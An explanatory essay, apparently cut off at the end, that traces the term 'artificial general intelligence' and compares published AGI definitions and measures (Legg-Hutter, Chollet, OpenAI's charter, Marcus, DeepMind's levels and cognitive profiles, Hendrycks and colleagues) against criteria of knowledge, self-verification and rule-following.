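# What counts as artificial general intelligence, and whether current models meet criteria of knowledge, verification and rule-following

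## The term artificial general intelligence and the three criteria

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with broad competence that is, on most definitions, at least at human level. In September 2026 OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote a few days later that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society replied in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

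The dispute over whether current models count as artificial general intelligence (AGI) is partly about what the term means and partly about how to interpret evidence that both sides accept. People often cite three requirements for general intelligence that current models may not meet. A system should know what it states, be able to check its own claims, and follow rules consistently. No established definition of AGI consists of exactly these three requirements.

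### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. The paper argues that fully automated arms production would make a confrontation between equal powers unstable. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can take over from a human mind in nearly any industrial or military operation. They did not have to copy the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people at jobs like running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

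Hardly anyone noticed the phrase in Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but found nothing better, and he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), people were applying the label "artificial intelligence" to chess programs and spam filters by about 2000, and these researchers wanted a term for the field's original ambition.

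The word "general" marked a contrast with narrow AI, which performs well on one kind of task but cannot carry the skill over to others. IEEE's reference entry *Artificial general intelligence* gives translation, protein structure prediction and game play as examples of narrow work, and treats the transfer of competence between domains as the distinguishing property of AGI. The name "strong AI" was already available, but Goertzel disliked it because it implied that existing systems were weak, which seemed unfair given how well Deep Blue played chess, and because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

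Goertzel also conceded that no real system will ever be totally general, which makes generality a matter of degree. People have since confused generality with level of intelligence, but Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), points out that the two are independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but, in the view of Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas, already general. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI, if one uses the term for breadth and the other for breadth plus superhuman skill.

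### What a large language model does

The systems in dispute are large language models. Each is a neural network, which can be treated here as a very large collection of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers, using enormous quantities of text, so that the word or fragment that actually came next gets a higher probability. Predicting the next word of a chemistry textbook well requires some knowledge of chemistry, and Musser reports Agüera y Arcas's argument that the task forces a model to acquire considerable knowledge of the world along with grammar.

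Developers then train the network further by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, and setting it problems in mathematics or programming where a computer can score the result. In use, the model produces one fragment, adds it to the text, and repeats. Current models typically write out long working before the answer. They also run inside a harness, the software that feeds the model input, keeps its memory and carries out its actions, such as searching the web or running code.

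The important point for the three criteria is that no one enters a fact or a rule into the network during this procedure as a separate item that an engineer could later look up. An operator can write rules into the text that goes to the model, but the model receives them as more text, and whether its output follows them depends on the same trained numbers as everything else.

### Three criteria, each with two readings

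Suppose a town grants parking permits only to people who have lived there for six months, and a clerk handles the applications. A good clerk knows the regulation, checks each form against it, and applies it alike to every applicant. One can judge whether the clerk does these things from the clerk's actions, whatever happens inside the clerk's head (a behavioural reading), or from how the clerk arrives at those actions (a process reading).

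**Knowledge.** The criterion is that a system know what it states and not merely produce true sentences. The clerk knows that the period is six months. Behaviourally, this means giving the right figure however an applicant words the question, drawing the obvious consequences, and admitting ignorance where the regulation is unfamiliar. On the process reading the answer must also rest on suitable grounds, such as having read the regulation. Now picture a clerk who says "six months" purely because those words usually follow that question, and who would have said them just as readily if the regulation said twelve. This clerk can pass an oral examination and still fail the process reading. (How good the grounds must be is itself open to argument. Reliable hearsay from colleagues would satisfy many people.)

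The **verification** criterion requires a system to be able to check whether its own claims and results are correct. For example, the clerk compares the date on the form with the date on the tenancy agreement before confirming the decision. On the behavioural reading, the clerk meets the criterion if mistakes get caught and a "checked" stamp reliably accompanies a correct decision. On the process reading, a comparison must actually take place, and it must be capable of finding a mismatch. A clerk who stamps every form unread, in a month when every applicant happens to qualify, makes no wrong decisions but has not checked anything. Similarly, a language model can generate a statement that it has double-checked an answer, but the statement alone does not establish that any checking affected the result.

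**Rule-following** requires a system to apply a stated or learned rule correctly whenever that rule applies. The clerk must hold a neighbour to the same six months as a stranger, and a messy form to the same standard as a neat one. On the behavioural reading, the decisions must agree with the rule, while on the process reading the rule must also produce them. A clerk might ignore the dates and grant a permit to anyone with a library card, in a town where the library issues cards to all residents after exactly six months. This clerk would satisfy only the behavioural reading, because every decision would match the regulation but result from a different rule.

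In the library card example, the clerk starts making mistakes if the library changes its policy. A defender of the behavioural reading can say that the fault was behavioural all along and that a wider test would have found it. A defender of the process reading can reply that nobody tests every case in advance, and that we ask about method to predict the untested ones. IEEE's entry reports a similar argument about AI, that passing a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) cannot establish what method the system used. That seems right, although a benchmark full of unfamiliar cases rules out more shortcuts than one full of familiar ones. Some people hold the stronger view that method would matter even if behaviour never differed, and no test result will change their minds. Gubrud's definition is mostly behavioural, since he cared about whether a machine could do the job and did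 not require it to be conscious.

### Two things called verification

"Verification" has two easily confused meanings in this dispute. The criterion above concerns a system checking its own claims, but the word can also refer to outsiders checking a company's claim that its system is AGI.

This second kind had contractual force for a while. Huxiu recounts that OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring added an independent expert panel, which would have had to confirm any AGI declaration the company made under its agreement with Microsoft. An April 2026 revision replaced the AGI trigger with fixed dates. Only testing by outside bodies remains. For the September release, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a score of 99.9% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's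 models and 62.7% with the foundation's neutral one. The foundation called this meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

The foundation could confirm a score without confirming the larger claim because outside verification of AGI requires an agreed definition of general intelligence. A model needs no such definition to check a sum or run a program it has written. In the Information Age article *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said she did not think Astra had achieved AGI because there is "no sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" to judge it by. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales doubted in the same article that there will ever be a single test. Neither objection concerns how well Astra checks its own work. A panel using a purely economic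 definition could even certify a system that checks its work badly, provided the system did enough valuable work. From here on, "the verification criterion" means only a system's checking of its own claims.

### Roots in symbolic AI

The three criteria are older than language models. From the 1950s, much AI research was symbolic, meaning that programmers wrote facts and rules in a formal language and a program derived conclusions from them. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built some of the first such programs, argued in 1976 that manipulating symbols is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. The requirements of the process readings are fairly clear for a program of this type. A fact is a database entry, a check retraces the steps of a derivation, and a rule applies whenever its conditions are met.

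The most determined attempt to build a general system this way is Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in 1984. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the fullest statement of the criteria and uses Cyc as its model. Its second author, Gary Marcus, is a long-standing critic of language models. In September 2026, he was among those who objected that Huang had given neither a definition nor sufficient evidence, as Diario TI reported in *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

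Lenat and Marcus illustrate how Cyc reasons with a small example. A person sees their daughter take her first step: is the person smiling? The program has rules such as

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

which means that people love their children. Other rules state that a daughter is a child, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that such an accomplishment by someone you love makes you happy, and that happy people smile. The program assumes the opposite of what it wants to show, namely that the person is not smiling, and combines the rules two at a time. After about half a dozen steps it reaches a contradiction and rejects the assumption. The chain of steps is then available as the answer to "why?". Lenat and Marcus call the result a strong argument and not a proof, because rules like "people love their children" are only true by default.

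Their paper lists sixteen abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have. Six are close to the criteria of knowledge, verification and rule-following, although the paper does not group them that way.

| Criterion | Nearest item in Lenat and Marcus | What the item requires |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 16, broad and deep knowledge | A shared base of common sense, plus the ability to find facts, understand them and reason from them |
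| Knowledge and verification | 12, meta-knowledge and meta-reasoning | An accurate picture of what the system does and does not know, with guesses presented as guesses |
| Verification | 1, explanation | An account of the reasoning behind any answer, with a source for each piece of it |
| Verification | 9, defeasibility | Revision of earlier beliefs and answers when new information arrives |
| Rule-following | 2, deduction | Drawing the conclusions that people would draw, and recognising blatant contradictions |
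| Rule-following | 13, explicit ethics | Adherence to guiding principles that everyone affected can inspect |

Of the three criteria, rule-following matches Lenat and Marcus's list least closely. Item 13 is about which principles a system should hold, and they expect those principles to conflict and have exceptions, so a system can't follow them well by applying them mechanically. Their complaints about the chatbots of 2023 show the demand for consistency more clearly. They cite a study in which models' answers on whether a number is prime changed from one month to the next. They also describe ChatGPT giving a physician a reference to a journal article that did not exist, and saying that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. These examples illustrate the three criteria, but the models are several generations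 old, so the examples are not evidence about current ones.

The remaining ten items include analogy, modelling other people's minds, sufficient speed and, where the work needs it, perception and movement. Cyc had trouble with some of these. By 2023 it contained tens of millions of assertions, written by hand over some 2,000 person-years, but Lenat and Marcus admit that it was often too slow and handled ordinary language less well than ChatGPT. Its general-purpose theorem prover had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, so the team had switched it off and relied on over 1,100 specialised reasoners. A system can therefore do well on the process readings and still lack the broad competence that the word "general" was meant to convey. Lenat and Marcus concluded that a trustworthy general AI would need to combine the two approaches, with each checking the other. Cyc's philosophy has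 not spread through AI research, possibly because the system is closed, according to *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), a follow-up that otherwise shares their diagnosis.

Lenat and Marcus want these abilities in a general AI "if it is to be trusted where the cost of error is high", which is a condition for trusting a system and not obviously a condition for being AGI. They acknowledge that their standard of explanation is higher than the one people usually hold each other to, and that people are inconsistent about revising outdated conclusions. Anyone who uses the list to define human-level intelligence therefore has to explain why a machine should need abilities that many humans exercise only some of the time.

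## The main definitions and what each requires

Most proposed definitions and measures of AGI avoid this difficulty because they are based only on how well a machine performs, usually compared with some group of humans. They rarely include knowledge, verification or rule-following as separate requirements. A machine may still need all three to pass, and sometimes a single word, such as "autonomous" or "reliability", implies one of them.

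*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes an early definition from a book that Goertzel and Pennachin published in 2007. The definition requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", along with the ability to solve varied problems and to learn to solve new ones. Most later definitions don't include self-understanding.

### Legg and Hutter: reward across all environments

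Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, also worked on measuring intelligence mathematically. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condenses ten definitions by psychologists and others into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then expresses this as a formula.

At each turn, the agent acts and its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward is used to convey the goal, as a treat is with a dog, because a tester cannot assume that an arbitrary machine will understand an explanation. In one example, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads, keeping the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one. If they are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

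The formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, described by the probability it gives to each possible next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
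- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of program length halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, even though a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

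A toy example with three environments shows how strongly the weights favour simple environments. In the first, the agent earns reward whenever its action differs from its previous one, so it should alternate. The second is the coin game with biased coins, and the third is chess. The example compares a simple learner that cannot play chess with a chess program that can do nothing else. The values of K and V below are invented.

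| Environment | K | Weight | V, learner | Weight × V, learner | V, chess program | Weight × V, chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating game | 3 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.1125 | 0.1 | 0.0125 |
| Biased coins | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.6 | 0.01875 | 0.1 | 0.0031 |
| Chess | 10 | 0.00098 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.00098 |
| Sum | | | | 0.131 | | 0.017 |

The learner scores about eight times as much. Perfect chess adds only 0.00098 to an agent's score, and the learner could gain the same amount by raising its reward in the alternating game from 0.900 to 0.908. A real description of chess would need far more than ten bits, so chess would have negligible weight. Legg and Hutter likewise conclude that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue ranks below a very basic learning program on their measure. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would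 be useless until engineers reworked it.

The weights are also the most disputed part of the formula. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the mathematics. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) repeats a more technical objection, that a suitable choice of reference computer can make any software agent score as optimal. Legg and Hutter had pointed out that changing the computer alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable computers. This defence depends on which computers count as reasonable, because each bit changes the weight by a factor of two. If the reference computer in the toy case had chess built in, so that one bit was enough to describe chess, the chess program would score about 0.52 and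 the learner would stay at 0.13.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. The definition also doesn't specify a score at which AGI begins. Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans would score particularly high, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. People still use the measure as a theoretical standard, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes progress in AI as an increase in an agent's hypothetical Legg-Hutter score.

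The formula places no limits on an agent's internal workings, so it fits only the behavioural reading of the three criteria. Legg and Hutter use the example of a library to argue that containing a lot of knowledge is not sufficient for intelligence unless the agent can use it for some purpose. An agent that fails to notice its own mistakes will lose reward wherever they matter, but the formula does not measure checking separately. The relevant rules are the regularities of each environment, which the agent has to discover and exploit.

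Legg and Hutter distinguish good judgement from luck. They imagine a questioner who gives you ten dollars each time you answer "yes" but will shoot you, without warning, if you say it in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent person who has missed the pattern might say "no" and survive. The clerk who stamps forms without reading them can be lucky in the same way. Legg and Hutter average performance over so many environments that luck cancels out, so they don't need to examine the agent's internal workings.

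### Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skill

An agent can do well on the Legg-Hutter measure because its designers built in a lot of knowledge. François Chollet, an AI researcher, thought a measure of intelligence must correct for this kind of advantage. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks, taking account of its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience (what it has practised or seen since), and how far the tasks differ from that experience.

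Chollet's definition measures how efficiently a machine learns. In a crude version, the score is the skill reached divided by the sum of prior knowledge and experience, with extra credit for tasks unlike anything the system has met before. We judge people in a similar way. If two people reach the same standard at a new card game, one after ten hours and the other after a thousand, most of us would say that the first has more talent for card games. We would reconsider if we learned that the first person grew up playing a nearly identical game.

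Stored knowledge is in the denominator of that fraction, so if two systems perform equally well, the one that started with more relevant knowledge gets the lower score. This is because a system with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data can become highly skilled at any number of tasks and still be unable to handle a new one. The extreme case is a program that looks up every answer in a table. A system that knows little and learns nothing also scores low, because it has no skill to put in the numerator.

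Chollet's view is almost the opposite of that of Lenat and Marcus, who list broad and deep knowledge as a requirement. On Chollet's view, a large language model trained on most of the published material on contract law shows knowledge but very little intelligence when it answers questions about contracts well.

Legg and Hutter recognized the issue when they asked whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. They said that solving a hard problem immediately depends on experience, while intelligence is the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows. But their formula scores the agent with anything already built into it. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* treats Chollet's definition as a descendant of theirs because both equate simplicity with generality. I consider Chollet's correction for prior knowledge more than a minor amendment, since it can reverse the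 ranking of two systems.

Chollet's definition doesn't fully fit either reading. The tests measure only behaviour, but two systems that behave identically can get different scores if one of them had more training. The scorer therefore needs to know the system's history, though not its internal mechanism. In practice, nobody can measure exactly how much relevant knowledge a language model absorbed in training. Chollet recommended comparing general AI with humans on tasks that draw on similar basic prior knowledge, and his ARC puzzles, of which ARC-AGI-3 is the latest version, follow that approach.

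Chollet's efficiency measure does not score verification separately, and it rewards learning a new rule from little experience more than applying a familiar one without error. A person can learn a rule quickly and then apply it carelessly. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to it, which seems fair.

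### OpenAI's charter: economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Chollet's correction for training does not apply to this definition, because an employer cares how well a system does the job, regardless of how much training it needed.

Each part of the wording is ambiguous. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours worked or wages paid, which would give different answers. "Humans" could mean average workers or the best ones. It is also unclear whether the work includes physical labour, a large part of any economy. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) notes that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021 and infers that the company probably did not mean to include physical labour. These ambiguities mattered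 more while OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft depended on an AGI declaration.

Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, reviewed nine definitions and saw advantages in this one. It applies regardless of how a system works, and economic value offers a possible measure. But some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. They also object that a system must be in use before it produces any economic value. For example, a country's law might require a human to prepare accounts. A system that could prepare them better than any accountant would earn nothing there, but Morris and colleagues would still judge it by its ability.

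The charter's definition is entirely behavioural. A system must know enough and follow rules strictly enough to do the work, and for payroll or drug dosing that standard is very strict. The phrase "highly autonomous" makes verification matter, because a system that works alone for a week, with no human checking its output, has to catch its own mistakes or make very few. The definition sets no maximum error rate. Since the test is to outperform humans, a system that made more errors than a person but worked a thousand times faster might qualify in jobs where errors do little harm.

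### Marcus: reliability as part of the definition

Gary Marcus's definition at least partly closes this loophole. *Stop treating \`AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) gives his 2022 wording, which requires AGI to be flexible and general, with "resourcefulness and reliability" at least matching those of humans. A system that performs very well on average but fails unpredictably on easy cases might meet the charter's definition, but it would not meet Marcus's if humans are more reliable on those cases.

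Marcus also proposed five tasks as a test: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. The programming task demands so much reliability that a system would in practice have to verify its own work. Suppose that a system gets each line right 99.99% of the time and that errors are independent. The chance that all 10,000 lines are right is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. To do much better, the system has to find and fix its own bugs, because improving its first-attempt accuracy further soon becomes impractical. Human programmers also have to find and fix their bugs, and few of them would pass this test.

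Morris and colleagues approve of attaching tasks to a definition, but they doubt that passing these five would be enough for AGI. They also point out that the cooking task requires a robot, while most definitions of AGI do not require one.

Reliability is close to the rule-following criterion, since a reliable system applies the same rule to the messy form as to the neat one. But Marcus's definition sets the bar at human reliability, and humans are inconsistent too. Someone who cites it against a current model therefore needs to compare the model with people on the same task, not just list its errors. The definition is also behavioural and omits the explanations and traceable sources on Lenat and Marcus's list.

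### DeepMind: from levels to profiles

In a 2023 paper, Morris and colleagues proposed a grid that classifies systems by performance and by generality, which is either narrow or general. They thought a single threshold was the wrong format for a definition. A September 2025 version of the paper renamed the fourth level from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". Below are the levels above zero, with some of the paper's examples of narrow systems.

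| Level | Minimum performance on most tasks in scope | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

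The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. On the general side of the grid, the paper rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI" and placed no system at a higher level. The 2025 version kept these ratings, but they date from September 2023 and don't cover current models. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), reported the same rating for systems from around 2024.

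The grid puts several rival definitions on one scale. Morris and colleagues suggest that "Competent AGI" matches what many people have meant by the term, and that the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to "Exceptional AGI". Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI. Morris and colleagues place this view at "Emerging". They agree that those models were general, but say that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, does not yet perform well enough.

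One of the paper's six principles is to focus on capabilities, not processes, so a system does not have to think or understand in a human-like way to qualify. The knowledge criterion therefore amounts to performance on factual tasks, one of the areas where the 2023 models were still at "Emerging". According to a footnote, process-based measures may become practical as researchers get better at inspecting the inside of neural networks.

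Morris and colleagues treat verification more explicitly. They do not require physical tasks, but they do require metacognitive ones, in which a system manages its own thinking. A general system must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help. Knowing when to ask depends on calibration, the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. They describe a calibrated model as one that can predict how well it will do on a task and judge afterwards how well it did. The verification criterion, read behaviourally, requires these same two abilities.

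They are less definite about consistency. In one place they say that a system can be denied a level if someone finds tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. In another they say that the required pass rate will be very high but probably not 100%, since individual humans are also uneven and still generally intelligent. Both statements are reasonable, but together they leave open how many failures a system may have, which is what people dispute when they point to a clever model's silly mistakes. The paper does not propose a benchmark that would settle this. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts a different objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who criticized the grid for treating generality as all or nothing and proposed five degrees of it, based on how many kinds of task a system masters.

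In March 2026 DeepMind published a second framework, which replaces the single level with a profile of scores. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give a system and a sample of people the same tasks, preferably unpublished so that the system cannot have seen them in training, and report what percentage of the people it outperforms on each faculty. A system that scored above the human median on all ten would match at least half the sample on every faculty. If it fell below the median on even one, it would probably do some real work poorly.

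The comparison group has also changed, from people skilled at the task in the earlier paper to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system that drafts contracts as well as the median lawyer would be at the 50th percentile on the old scale and near the top on the new one.

This framework covers all three criteria to some extent. Factual knowledge comes under memory. Metacognition includes confidence calibration, noticing errors and correcting them, so the framework treats verification in more detail than any of the other definitions. Rule-following comes under both reasoning, which includes deduction from premises and rules, and executive functions, which include suppressing a habitual response in favour of the appropriate one. However, Burnell and colleagues treat variation in a system's results across repeated attempts as a source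 of uncertainty about its score, whereas under a criterion of consistent rule-following that variation would itself be a failure.

The framework is officially about what a system can do rather than how it does it, but its definition of reasoning includes a condition about process: automatic pattern matching would not typically count. A tester could not apply that condition by looking only at correct conclusions. They would need either to examine the mechanism or to use problems designed so that pattern matching gives the wrong answer.

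Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people use. This complicates the knowledge criterion, because if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures what it remembers. At minimum, they require that the human participants get the same tools. They show profiles only for hypothetical systems, and say that good tests are especially scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), came with a public competition to build such tests.

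### Hendrycks and colleagues: ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had already reported actual scores. It defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. Marcus, Yoshua Bengio and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also co-wrote the paper. To make the definition measurable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which abilities tend to go together in people's test results. The theory arranges intelligence as a hierarchy, with broad abilities such as memory and reasoning near the top and many narrow ones below. Most major IQ tests now draw on it.

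Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities and weighted each at 10%. A system with all of them scores 100%, which they equate with AGI. These are the scores for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability (maximum 10% each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Recognising words, comprehension, composition, usage | 6% | 10% |
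| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, other people's minds, adapting to feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating text, sound and images | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and retaining new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall, avoiding hallucination | 4% | 4% |
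| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Simple tasks done quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Both models are now old. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two, so there was no official score for a model like GPT-6 Astra. The table is useful mainly for showing how the definition works.

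This scheme scores knowledge and hallucination separately. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and it does not lower the score for general knowledge, where GPT-5 gets 9 of 10 points, losing one on culture. Hallucinations count under memory retrieval, which has 6 points for fluent recall and 4 for avoiding made-up answers. Both models got 4 points for recall and none for avoiding made-up answers. A system can therefore get nearly full marks for knowledge while frequently inventing facts, which can lower its total score by at most 4 points out of 100.

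There is a reasonable argument for this separation, since a student who knows a lot of history but bluffs when stuck has two distinct traits, and a teacher would want to know about both. But the knowledge criterion set out earlier includes admitting ignorance, so a 9 out of 10 for "general knowledge" does not mean that GPT-5 nearly met that criterion.

Verification has no entry of its own. Avoiding hallucination is the closest, and careful proofreading counts for a small part of the reading and writing score, but nothing corresponds to DeepMind's metacognition. The rule-following items are scattered. GPT-5 scored 2 of 2 for deduction, 2 of 4 for induction (discovering a rule), and 0 of 1 for inferring an unstated rule from feedback. Remembering a user's rules and applying them consistently over time comes under memory storage, where both models scored zero. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists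 to Clusters*, adds that the method tests each system only once, which is a poor way to detect inconsistency.

Reynolds objects mainly to the equal weights. A system with 90% of the marks for speed and none for memory storage would score 9 points from those two abilities, as if speed could make up for being unable to retain anything new. He doubts that such a system deserves to be called generally intelligent. He says many models at the time were in this position and relied on long inputs or external search to imitate a lasting memory.

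Hendrycks and colleagues give breadth as their reason for equal weights, but a stronger defense is that the weights don't affect whether a system counts as AGI. They reserve the name for a score of 100%, which requires full marks in every area. A system with no memory storage, for example, can score at most 90% with equal weights, and it would still fall short of 100% with any other set of positive weights.

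They do affect how far away AGI seems, and the paper presents 57% as a measure of the remaining gap. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that in humans a severe deficit in one area usually impairs the whole. Instead of taking a plain average of the ten scores, it raises each score to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root, using a range of values for p. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and smaller values penalise low scores more heavily. Applying several methods to the published scores gives the following totals.

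| Way of combining the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 27% | 57% |
| Double weight for memory storage | 25% | 52% |
| Leaving out speed and auditory processing | 30% | 60% |
| Exponent p = 0.5 | 15% | 49% |
| Geometric mean (p approaching 0) | 0% | 0% |

Moderate changes to the weights move the totals by only a few points, so Reynolds's objection has little effect on them. Whether strengths can compensate for weaknesses matters more. If they can't, a single zero makes the total zero, and the large improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 disappears. I think the ten separate scores are more informative than any of the totals.

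Another objection is to using human tests on machines. Legg and Hutter warned in 2007 that an IQ test assumes the person taking it is not a collection of special-purpose routines for answering IQ questions, which is safe to assume of people but not of computers. Hendrycks and colleagues try to address this by specifying kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, and by testing narrow abilities separately so that a strength in one area cannot hide a gap in another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits them with fixing the ten areas in advance, which stops a developer from choosing a favourable subset. It also notes that their definition does not require transfer to new conditions, which was Chollet's central concern.

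### The definitions against the three criteria

None of these definitions requires a system's statements to rest on suitable grounds, which is what the knowledge criterion means on its process reading. The argument that a language model cannot be AGI because it merely produces true sentences, without such grounds, therefore adds a requirement to the published definitions. It may be a good reason to change them, but it does not show that a model fails them as written. Complaints about unnoticed errors and inconsistency are different, because several of the definitions already cover these problems in some form.

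| Definition | Knowledge | Verification | Rule-following | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Only where it earns reward | No separate requirement | Discovering and exploiting regularities | Behavioural |
| Chollet | Counts as a cost | None | Learning new rules from little experience | Behavioural, but depends on the system's history |
| OpenAI's charter | As much as the work needs | Implied by "highly autonomous" | As strict as the work needs | Behavioural |
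| Marcus | Implied by generality | Implied by reliability | Reliability at human level or above | Behavioural |
| Levels of AGI, Morris and colleagues | Factual tasks | Explicit: calibration, knowing when to ask for help | Some failures allowed, number unspecified | Behavioural, as a stated principle |
| Cognitive framework, Burnell and colleagues | Explicit, under memory | Explicit: calibration, noticing and correcting errors | Deduction and suppressing habits; variation between attempts counts as uncertainty | Behavioural, except for one condition on reasoning |
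| Hendrycks and colleagues | Explicit: 10% | Indirect: mainly the 4% for avoiding hallucination | Scattered across reasoning and memory storage | Behavioural |

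## The case that current models already qualify

Most published definitions of AGI judge only behaviour, so someone who thinks that current models qualify needs to show that the models do sufficiently varied things sufficiently well, but doesn't need a theory of what happens inside them. Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026), who come from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science, try to show this in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a short commentary in *Nature*. It appeared in February, seven months before the declarations by Brockman and Huang.

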